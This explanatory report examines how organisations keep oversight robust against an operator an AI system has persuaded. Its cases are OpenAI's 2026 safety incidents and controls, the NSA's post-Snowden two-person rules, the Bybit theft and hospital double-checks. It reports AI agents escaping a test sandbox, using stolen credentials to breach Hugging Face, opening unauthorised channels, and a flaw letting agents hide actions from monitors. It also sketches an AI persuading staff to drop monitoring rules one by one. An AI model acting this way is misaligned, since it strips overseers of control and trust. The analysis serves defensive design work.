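The company can recover much of the lost time by requiring approval only for actions that change something. If Somarouthu's figure held for its own agent, about 31 of every 1,000 tool calls would then need a person's approval. The company would also have to require approval for some risky reads, because an agent that reads a file of passwords can use them later.

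A finished brief from the agent, like the one at AWS, helps people handle an alarm quickly. But someone deciding whether to give the agent a new permission should see the underlying records as well as the agent's account, or hear from a colleague who has read them.

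## Weakening oversight: OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's employees, executives and outside assessors disagreed in public about how closely to watch the company's models. The case is useful here because the disagreements showed who could reduce, delay or overrule that oversight, and an executive persuaded by an AI system would have the same powers as one worried about a deadline. There is no public evidence that an AI system persuaded anyone at OpenAI to weaken oversight that year.

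### The warnings and the July breach

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they feared that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times, which saw the emails, reported that the executives ignored the warnings. According to a photo caption in The Straits Times' reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This account comes from the New York Times alone. OpenAI's later changes are better documented because the company described many of them itself.

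In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press (2026). OpenAI's investigation found that the agents had exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and set up unauthorised communication channels, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

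OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack it already understood, so the system might do worse against an unfamiliar attack. The result still supports the two employees' general point that the monitoring of tests mattered, but it doesn't show that whatever they were asking for would have caught the agents.

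The executives' reported answer would not have broken the first invariant, which forbids any one person to disable or blind oversight. They kept their existing monitoring while the models became more capable, and a rule that requires approval for changes to monitoring does not apply when nobody changes it. A company can close this gap by requiring someone outside the team to confirm, before each new model is tested, that the monitoring is good enough. A manager in a hurry would then need that person's signature and could not go ahead by leaving an email unanswered.

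In August OpenAI tightened its sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's account. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, says in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope.

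The pauses were expensive, and they show that OpenAI will sometimes choose caution over speed, but not that anyone could have forced it to. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's culture puts growth before safety.

### Who decides when a model may advance

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train, test and use the model inside sandboxes, and frontier training takes place without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, customers get access to it. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Early on, OpenAI is less certain that the model is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, so the company relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Later it relies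 more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

The review before internal deployment matters most for persuasion. According to IT之家's summary, once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Passing the review therefore has much the same effect as a very large tool grant, which under the third invariant no one person should be able to make. Many more employees also start working with the model then, which gives it most of its chances to persuade them.

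OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording doesn't specify who makes the determinations or who chooses which ones go to the advisory group. If the manager who wants the model to advance makes that choice, a persuaded manager could decide not to refer the determination.

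In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI had given the board a veto over those decisions when it announced the advisory group in 2023, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). In 2024 the committee gained the power to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

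| Who | Published role | What a persuaded operator would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who carry out the safety review | Judge whether a model's protections are sufficient for the next stage | How many must agree, and whether they can belong to the model's own team |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Whether it sees every judgment or only some |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendations | Whether one executive is enough |
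| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees these decisions and can delay a release | Whether it can also hold back training or internal use |

Accounts differ on who has the power to delay a release. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* attributes it to the committee, whereas Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* describes the committee as exercising it with the full board. The difference matters because restricting a model should take few people, and a committee that can act alone can stop a release even if most directors want to go ahead.

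Both accounts also concern releases, but a model deployed internally may have been talking to employees for months before the company decides whether to release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommended that each company set up a team to run internal deployment and a board to oversee it. The paper found that rules for internal deployment appeared to be absent across the industry at the time. OpenAI's new review at the internal deployment stage is an improvement, but it would be much more useful against persuasion if the company stated that at least two people from different departments must agree, and that every decision to advance a model goes to the advisory group automatically. The roles may change again, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety rules.

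The advisory group is also less independent of the leadership than the separate names suggest, because its members are leaders of the company. The same release date can therefore put pressure on both the advisers and the decision-makers.

### Stopping a research job

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the process. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a researcher or an automated monitor orders a stop, the engine rejects the job's requests, and the model's output ceases within 35 seconds.

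The check's main strength is its location in the inference engine, where a persuaded researcher cannot remove it by editing her own experiment's code. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses every request, so an attacker who brings the system down halts the research without giving the model more freedom. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Only OpenAI has reported on how well these measures work.

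The company is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but most of the delay in a real incident probably comes from detecting the problem and getting a person to look at it. In September the monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to flag the model that had reached the internet, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. For comparison, 35 seconds is about 3% of 18 minutes.

Letting one person stop a job fits the principle that one person may tighten a restriction but several must agree to loosen it. Whether loosening also takes several people here depends on how a stopped job can resume. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. If that approval remains valid after the stop, the researcher could presumably request a new number and start the same work again. It would be safer to suspend the approval along with the job and require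 a second person to restore it.

The value of the approval also depends on the quality of the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, called safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. Six weeks later, OpenAI required an approved safety case before a job could run. The requirement is real progress, but an approver may be signing something much weaker than the term "safety case" implies.

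### Controls with no publicly named owner

Uncertainty about who holds these powers extends beyond OpenAI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three safety-engineering methods to an imaginary AI developer whose employees use an AI agent to write code. They based the developer on the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as other company reports and legislation. The paper came out in June, before the Hugging Face breach.

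The first method treats such documents as an early design and checks every control in it. For each one, the analyst asks who exercises the control, what that person is responsible for, what information comes back to them, and how they coordinate with others. Four controls had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
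- reporting incidents

California law already requires the risk assessments and summaries. Carlucci and colleagues' finding concerns what an outsider can verify, and they stress that companies may have assigned all four jobs internally without disclosing it.

They also found that one role could expand a model's use, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit, while no role had the authority to reduce it. Protecting against persuasion requires the reverse. If only the person who can loosen restrictions is identified, an AI system or a colleague acting for it can target that person, while a worried employee doesn't know whom to ask to tighten them. Control Room now lets OpenAI's researchers stop research jobs, which answers part of this criticism for that company.

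Another gap is that the public documents identify what enforces access permissions, lists of allowed commands, automatic tests and sandboxes, but not who decides what each should permit. Code reviewers look at individual changes, and nobody is responsible for judging their combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues use a method for studying how ordinary work drifts to describe the likely result: exceptions to permissions accumulate, somebody deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the amount of code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce safety, so several safeguards can weaken together.

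This method assumes that everyone is doing their best, and the researchers point out that it does not apply to an agent that deliberately works against the controls. Persuasion could make the drift worse. An AI system trying to reduce monitoring could recommend removing one noisy rule after another over several months, accurately stating the staff time each removal would save, without ever having to convince anyone to switch the monitor off. As with small tool grants, a second engineer who approved each change separately would miss the combined effect. The remedy is to assign someone to compare the whole set of rules with what it was six months earlier. Carlucci and colleagues suggest figures that would make this comparison easier, including the number and age of exceptions and the time from an alert to an intervention.

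A control can fail because it acts too late, even when its owner is known. In one failure described in the study, the order to stop the agent arrives after the harm because the alert waited in a queue or the procedure for acting on it took too long. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* adds figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures at the time. OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review came about 30 minutes later. An engineer can approve code and put it into use in that time. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

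Other analysts could draw up the study's imaginary company differently, the researchers used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they had no data on what happens inside any company. For these reasons, they did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. The paper is best read as a list of questions for a company to answer about itself, beginning with who holds each of the four controls.

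### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who notice a problem become more important when formal controls are unclear. News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

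OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. In September its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only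 reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak's job included working with the evaluation group METR, which had hired Greenblatt for its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, on that investigation. Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

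Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the account, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. If she is right, this was a case of privilege creep, because the company left her access in place long after she asked it to remove it.

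Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the disappearing messages may no longer exist. But the dispute reflects a real conflict, because a strict rule against disclosure stops justified warnings as well as leaks prompted by an AI system. Suppose an AI system has persuaded an engineer to pass secrets to a rival developer. She believes that she is acting for good reasons, and she contacts someone outside through a private app whose messages disappear. An employee who has found a serious danger, and whose managers will not listen, might do the same. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns, a fear that OpenAI's assurances were meant to prevent.

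A company can reduce the conflict by giving employees an approved channel to outside assessors and the board committee. The channel would keep a permanent record so that investigators could later check what an employee disclosed. The managers whom the employee criticises could not close it or decide what goes through it. Employees would then have little reason to use disappearing messages, so using them would be better evidence of wrongdoing than it is now. Korbak has similarly asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

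If one executive can dismiss the people who review a model, that executive can end the review without touching any software, and the first invariant fails. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, where an investigation came first. To prevent it, a company could require the board committee's agreement before dismissing anyone who monitors or reviews models. The company could still suspend that person's access immediately, because an employee suspected of leaking secrets should not keep it while the committee deliberates.

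### What outside assessors may see

Outside assessors are harder for a company's managers to overrule, and an AI system inside the company has had less time to persuade them. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a way for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to escape its restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. The review thus found a weakness of the general kind that the two employees had worried about. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research have not verified this.

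OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under a White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

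The terms, many of which thezvi quotes, differ widely. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for bad behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree the scope of a second study, on monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that thezvi compares to contract work.

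The restrictions on interviews are the most serious limitation for detecting a persuaded operator. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who suspects that a model has won over her manager would therefore find it hard to tell Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where the manager's change of mind might first show.

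OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Some of the publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

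Anthropic has promised METR broader access, though less is known about the details. Its October agreement covers office space, hardware, and internal tools and systems, according to the Journal's article in Hindustan Times. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, whereas OpenAI's employees need approval to talk freely to Apollo. The article does not specify whether METR can read Anthropic's internal messages or what it may publish, so it is too early to conclude that the public will learn more about Anthropic than about OpenAI.

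Anthropic's excluded categories include model architecture, the internal design of its models, which the company considers especially likely to leak. That commercial concern is reasonable, but Balesni's proposal at OpenAI was also about architecture, because some designs could make a model's reasoning impossible for people to read. If Anthropic adopted such a design, this rule would bar its employees from explaining it to METR, although METR might notice the effects when it tested the monitoring.

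The risk of leaks is also a reason to limit what assessors can do more than what they can see. An assessor who can read records and question staff might reveal a secret, but cannot switch off a monitor or copy a model's weights. The most useful records for assessing the danger of persuasion would be those of changes to monitoring rules, requests that reviewers refused, and warnings that managers overruled. thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments is mainly meant to check whether the company follows its own safety procedures. That check is the most likely to uncover these records.

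## Two-person control at the NSA after Snowden

Between the summer of 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden copied about 1.5 million classified documents from the networks of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. He worked for NSA contractors in Hawaii, mostly as a systems administrator, and passed some of the documents to journalists. The NSA responded with a two-person rule and dozens of other measures, and in 2016 government auditors examined seven of them.

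Snowden resembled an operator persuaded by an AI system in that his access was genuine and he said he was acting in the public interest. The House Intelligence Committee disputed his motives in its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), noting that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with anyone's privacy. The committee's staff interviewed neither Snowden nor his colleagues, so its description of him is second-hand. Its account of his methods relies largely on NSA documents.

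Vetting did not stop Snowden. A 2011 background check found nothing against him, although officials later called it incomplete because the investigators had never spoken to his former supervisors at the CIA. His first lie-detector test for the Hawaii job was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

### What one administrator could reach

Snowden gathered many of the files with two ordinary download programs that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. He gave them lists of web addresses, sometimes generated by a short script, and they fetched every page. He also used his administrator privileges to search his colleagues' personal network drives and copy what interested him. The committee concluded that none of his methods for gathering files required advanced computer skills, although James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told senators that Snowden was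 "pretty skilled at staying below the radar".

Another administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was unusually full and asked him why. Snowden gave a reason consistent with his duties, which included moving large numbers of files between servers.

File permissions often restrict everyone except administrators, because somebody has to be able to repair files, back them up and change the permissions. An administrator with no authority to read a report may therefore still be able to open it or copy it from a backup. The same person may also run the software that records who opened what. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress that administrators "set the conditions, the auditing and stuff" on a network, according to the transcript *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Disclosure of National Security Agency* (2013). Unless each log entry goes immediately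 to a machine that somebody else runs, an administrator may be able to edit the evidence against himself, which would break the fifth invariant.

Officials at the same hearing described much stricter rules for the NSA's database of American telephone records. Only 22 people could approve a number for a search, the agency logged every search, and the Justice Department reviewed samples every 90 days. Access to the data required special certificates, and Alexander said he was not aware that Snowden had ever had it. The NSA could evidently guard one database closely while an administrator copied from the rest of its network.

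An AI company could make the same mistake with its model weights. It might require two approvals for every researcher who requests the weights but overlook the storage system's administrator, who already has access to them.

### The disputed passwords

In November 2013 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that colleagues had given Snowden their passwords. According to the ABA Journal's account of the Reuters report, one source said the agency had removed a handful of people from their assignments. Another said Snowden might have persuaded up to 25 colleagues to share their passwords by telling them he needed them as an administrator. DW reported that Snowden denied this in an online chat in January 2014, writing, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers."

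The following month the NSA sent Congress a memo, which MPR News' *NSA* (2014) describes. A civilian employee had told the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, an electronic key that proves who someone is, to reach classified material that the agency had denied to Snowden. The employee typed in his password, and the memo alleges that Snowden captured it without his knowledge. The employee did not know that Snowden meant to reveal anything. He lost his security clearance and later resigned.

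A military employee and a contractor also lost their access, but the memo did not explain what they had done. Nextgov (2014) counted all three as having helped Snowden. The memo contradicts his claim that he never stole a password, but it does not support the figure of 25. The House committee wrote that he had asked several colleagues for their credentials, but it cited an NSA briefing, so this is not independent confirmation. Snowden had gone to Russia in June 2013, and no court had tested either account when the committee reported.

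If the memo is right, the episode shows a weakness in two-party control. Approval software can check that two different accounts were used, but not who used them, so an administrator who can sign in as a colleague can request a transfer from one account and approve it from the other.

### The two-person rule and the plan for fewer administrators

Alexander told the hearing on 18 June 2013 that the NSA was working on a two-person rule. In July he said the agency had implemented it, according to a news report quoted by the security specialist Bruce Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. An administrator like Snowden could now access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency had also locked its server rooms, which could be entered only by a team of two. But Alexander said the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix and the rule would take time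 to spread. Even at 20 sites every working day, the job would have taken about three years.

In August 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander announced that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90%, from roughly 1,000 to 100, according to ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*. The agency planned to automate much of their work. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, asked whether any administrator believed that 90% of the job could be automated.

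The two plans conflict over staffing. If 1,000 administrators had each worked alone and the remaining 100 had to do everything in pairs, 50 pairs would replace 1,000 people, and automation would have to take over 95% of the work. The real figure would have been lower because the rule covered only some tasks. Still, Schneier warned in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs.

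He still thought that limiting the number of trusted people was the best defence, and the number of possible pairs supports this view. If all administrators had the same permissions, any two of them could together defeat a two-person rule. Cutting the number of administrators from 1,000 to 100 would reduce the possible pairs from 499,500 to 4,950.

Both plans belonged to a programme of 40 measures called Secure the Net. The NSA's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress had separately ordered a two-person rule for the highest tier of administrators and some of the tier below.

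### The 2016 audit

Congress also ordered an independent check, which led to the Department of Defense Inspector General's report *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (29 August 2016). The government released a redacted version in June 2017 after The New York Times sued for it, according to Kahn (2017) in Lawfare.

The auditors worked from January to July 2016. They chose seven of the 40 measures, those they thought most relevant to the risk from people with privileged access, meaning powers well beyond those of an ordinary user. They visited NSA headquarters near Washington, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose the sites at random, and they did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had worked.

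| Measure | Result | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different powers | Implemented | A written policy defined each level of access |
| Count the administrators | Implemented | The NSA also removed privileges from people who did not need them |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented | No guidance on managing keys, and unlocked equipment at three sites |
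| Require two proofs of identity from administrators | Partly implemented | Some high-risk users were not yet covered |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented | The number rose after a recount |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on portable drives | Not effectively implemented | The number rose after a recount |
| Use software to monitor privileged users | Not effectively implemented | Monitoring was incomplete |

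Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General tested two-person access by reading the policies, interviewing data-centre managers, reviewing logs and trying to get into server racks, the cabinets that hold the machines. Staff followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the rooms, but the auditors found too little oversight of people and equipment inside. In Texas, Utah and North Carolina they saw unlocked racks. Locking the racks matters because a lock still protects the machines when one member of a pair steps out or looks away.

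The government blacked out much of this part of the report, including most of the definition of two-person access, so readers cannot tell whether one person could still enter a machine room alone.

The measure also applied to rooms, and an administrator can often copy files from a desk outside them. The House committee believed that requiring two people for transfers to portable drives would have greatly reduced what Snowden took, or stopped him. Secure the Net included such a rule, but it was not one of the seven measures in the audit. The committee may have been too confident, because Snowden's explanation had satisfied the colleague who asked about his full drive and might also have satisfied a second person at a transfer desk.

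### How the number of privileged users rose

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the list manually in a spreadsheet, but they no longer had it when the auditors asked for it. In the summer of 2013 the agency removed the privileges of a group of users and made them reapply by email with a justification. It then reported that it had reduced the number of privileged users, but officials could not supply the before and after figures that the auditors repeatedly requested. The number rose steadily once people began to re-enrol.

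Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the people the NSA allowed to move files on and off its systems with portable drives. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 it told everyone who wanted this authority to apply. Fewer people applied than the number of agents the NSA thought it had, which was an unsupported estimate. The agency counted the difference as a reduction and declared the measure complete in March, but the number of agents grew over the next 12 months.

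The government redacted all the real numbers, so this example of the error uses invented ones. Suppose an agency guesses that it has 500 transfer agents, asks them to reapply, receives 300 requests and reports a cut of 200. If there were only 300 agents to begin with, nobody has lost access. If the agency then approves another 50 over the following year, the risk has grown, but the official record still shows a reduction.

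The recount was still useful because it gave the agency a list to work from and made people justify powers they might have held for years. One senior official told the auditors that the exercise with transfer agents was meant to overhaul and vet the approvals, not to reduce their number, but the NSA had set itself a different goal. The growth also matters for two-person control, since each additional administrator is another colleague whom a persuaded operator could ask to act as the second person.

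### The NSA's reply and the question of later thefts

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations, though the auditors found some of its answers incomplete. For example, its plan to extend the second proof of identity still left out some administrators. The agency called its progress since 2013 "a good news story" and said it relied on several layers of protection because no single measure could remove the danger. The auditors accepted that the NSA had reduced some of the risk from insiders but maintained that it could have done more.

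Neither side could show whether the measures had prevented a theft. The auditors examined whether the controls existed and worked as intended, but had no counts of attempted thefts from before or after 2013 to compare. The House committee cited recent security breaches at the NSA as a reason for further work. A breach does not prove the measures useless, because the thief may have used a route they did not cover. A year without a known breach would be equally weak evidence that they worked, because a theft can go unnoticed. Snowden copied files for months and left for Hong Kong, and Alexander said that no red flags had gone up, according to Rappler.

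### From a written rule to an invariant

The auditors began work in January 2016, two and a half years after Alexander said that the NSA had implemented the two-person rule. The agency had also reported other measures as complete when they were only partly complete, and staff sometimes wrote the internal report on a measure after the agency had declared it finished. The auditors blamed the lack of an overall plan. They quoted an official who said that the NSA had cared more about taking action than about assessing specific risks. The agency described this as a sense of urgency. People under pressure to respond to a disaster can easily assume that a measure they ordered has been carried out, without meaning to deceive anyone.

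A written rule becomes an invariant only after someone independent has tried to break it and checked the exceptions. The Pentagon's inspector general was independent enough because he did not report to the NSA's director and Congress had ordered the audit. AI companies, by contrast, negotiate with their outside assessors over what the assessors may see. Trying the rack doors was also a better test than reading the policy that required locks.

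In a fuller test of the NSA's rule, an authorised administrator would have tried to enter a machine room alone, and then to copy a harmless marked file to a portable drive without a partner. Another administrator would have tried to approve his own request from a colleague's account. Each attempt should have failed and left a record that neither administrator could alter. The testers would then have tested the exceptions, such as whoever kept the spare keys, or the laboratory in North Carolina where the NSA was a tenant.

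They would also have needed a complete list of the people to test, which the NSA did not have when Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013.

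## When a second approver adds little: the Bybit theft and hospital double-checks

A two-person rule can fail even when its locks and account controls pass every test, because everyone who approves a request may be relying on the same false information. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from a wallet belonging to Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Any transfer from the wallet needed signatures from at least three authorised people. Bybit's own staff supplied them, thinking they were approving a routine transfer. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

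### How Bybit's signers approved the theft

The ether was in a cold wallet, a wallet whose secret keys are kept offline for safety. A smart contract, a program that runs on the cryptocurrency's own network, controlled the wallet and released money only after enough people had signed. Bybit's staff used Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another company, to see what they were signing.

Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how the attackers worked inside Safe's systems during one developer's normal hours, so that nobody noticed them. They then replaced some of the code on Safe's website with a version that affected only Bybit's wallets. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), they did this on 19 February, just under 47 hours before the theft. When Bybit's staff opened the next transfer, the screen showed the destination they expected. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*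 explains that the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet's smart contract.

Each signer had good reason to approve, because the screen showed the correct details for the transfer the company wanted to make. Enough authorised people approved that transfer, but the transaction they signed was a different one. If one of them had felt uneasy and phoned another, the colleague would have read out the same false details. Ten signers who all relied on that website would probably have signed it too.

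An interim report by the security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer. Bybit released the report on 26 February, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes the report as saying that investigators had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure. A second team examined the signers' machines and an archived copy of the altered code, and concluded that somebody had probably leaked or stolen access to the cloud account from which Safe served its website. Safe confirmed the investigators' findings.

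These were early findings, published within a week of the theft, but both teams traced the fault to a supplier that every signer depended on. Emptying the wallet was supposed to take at least three people, but one person who could alter Safe's website could get the three signatures without the signers knowing what they were approving. A company that lists who can approve a dangerous action therefore also needs to list who can change what the approvers see.

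### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Researchers have counted how often second checks fail in hospitals, where nurses check each other's work daily. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the original order without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying, "That's five millilitres, isn't it?" The second nurse then tends to see what she expects.

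For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded whether a second nurse checked each dose and whether that check was independent. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patient's medical record to find errors. The researchers also rated how serious each error could have been.

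The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for only 1.0%, or 36 doses. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Across all 3,563 doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the true difference could plausibly range from 35% lower to 21% higher. The potential severity of errors did not clearly differ either. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

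For the other 1,577 doses a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. Among these 1,577 doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check, and the errors were less serious. Nurses who ask for a check because something looks wrong may pay more attention than nurses who are following a rule. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks, and an observational study cannot fully separate the two explanations. The study also had too few independent checks, only 36, to show how well independent checking works. Its clearest finding is that staff almost always did the second check when the rule required it, but rarely did it independently, as the rule intended.

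Earlier research is too weak to settle the question. Koyama and colleagues (2020), three of whom also worked on the hospital study, found 13 relevant studies and rated only three as good. In one of the three, from Finland, double-checking was associated with 56% lower odds of an error. Another found no significant association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Several relied on staff to report their own errors, a method that misses many errors.

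In the one good-quality experiment, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient after researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Nurses caught the wrong dose in 33% of cases with a double-check and 9% without, and the wrong drug in 100% and 54%. However, the experiment was small, and the two groups handled different drugs, which may have affected how carefully they checked. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. Some junior nurses also failed to correct a senior colleague's mistake, the same deference Google's engineers warned about in approvals.

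The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, disputed the review's conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. The institute agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. Both positions fit the evidence, since a shortage of good studies does not show that independent checks fail.

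Other work helps explain why nurses slip into primed checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's units, describes these checks as a way to get two signatures when people and time are short, and calls the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole procedure for a dose that had not changed, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available all led staff to neglect checks.

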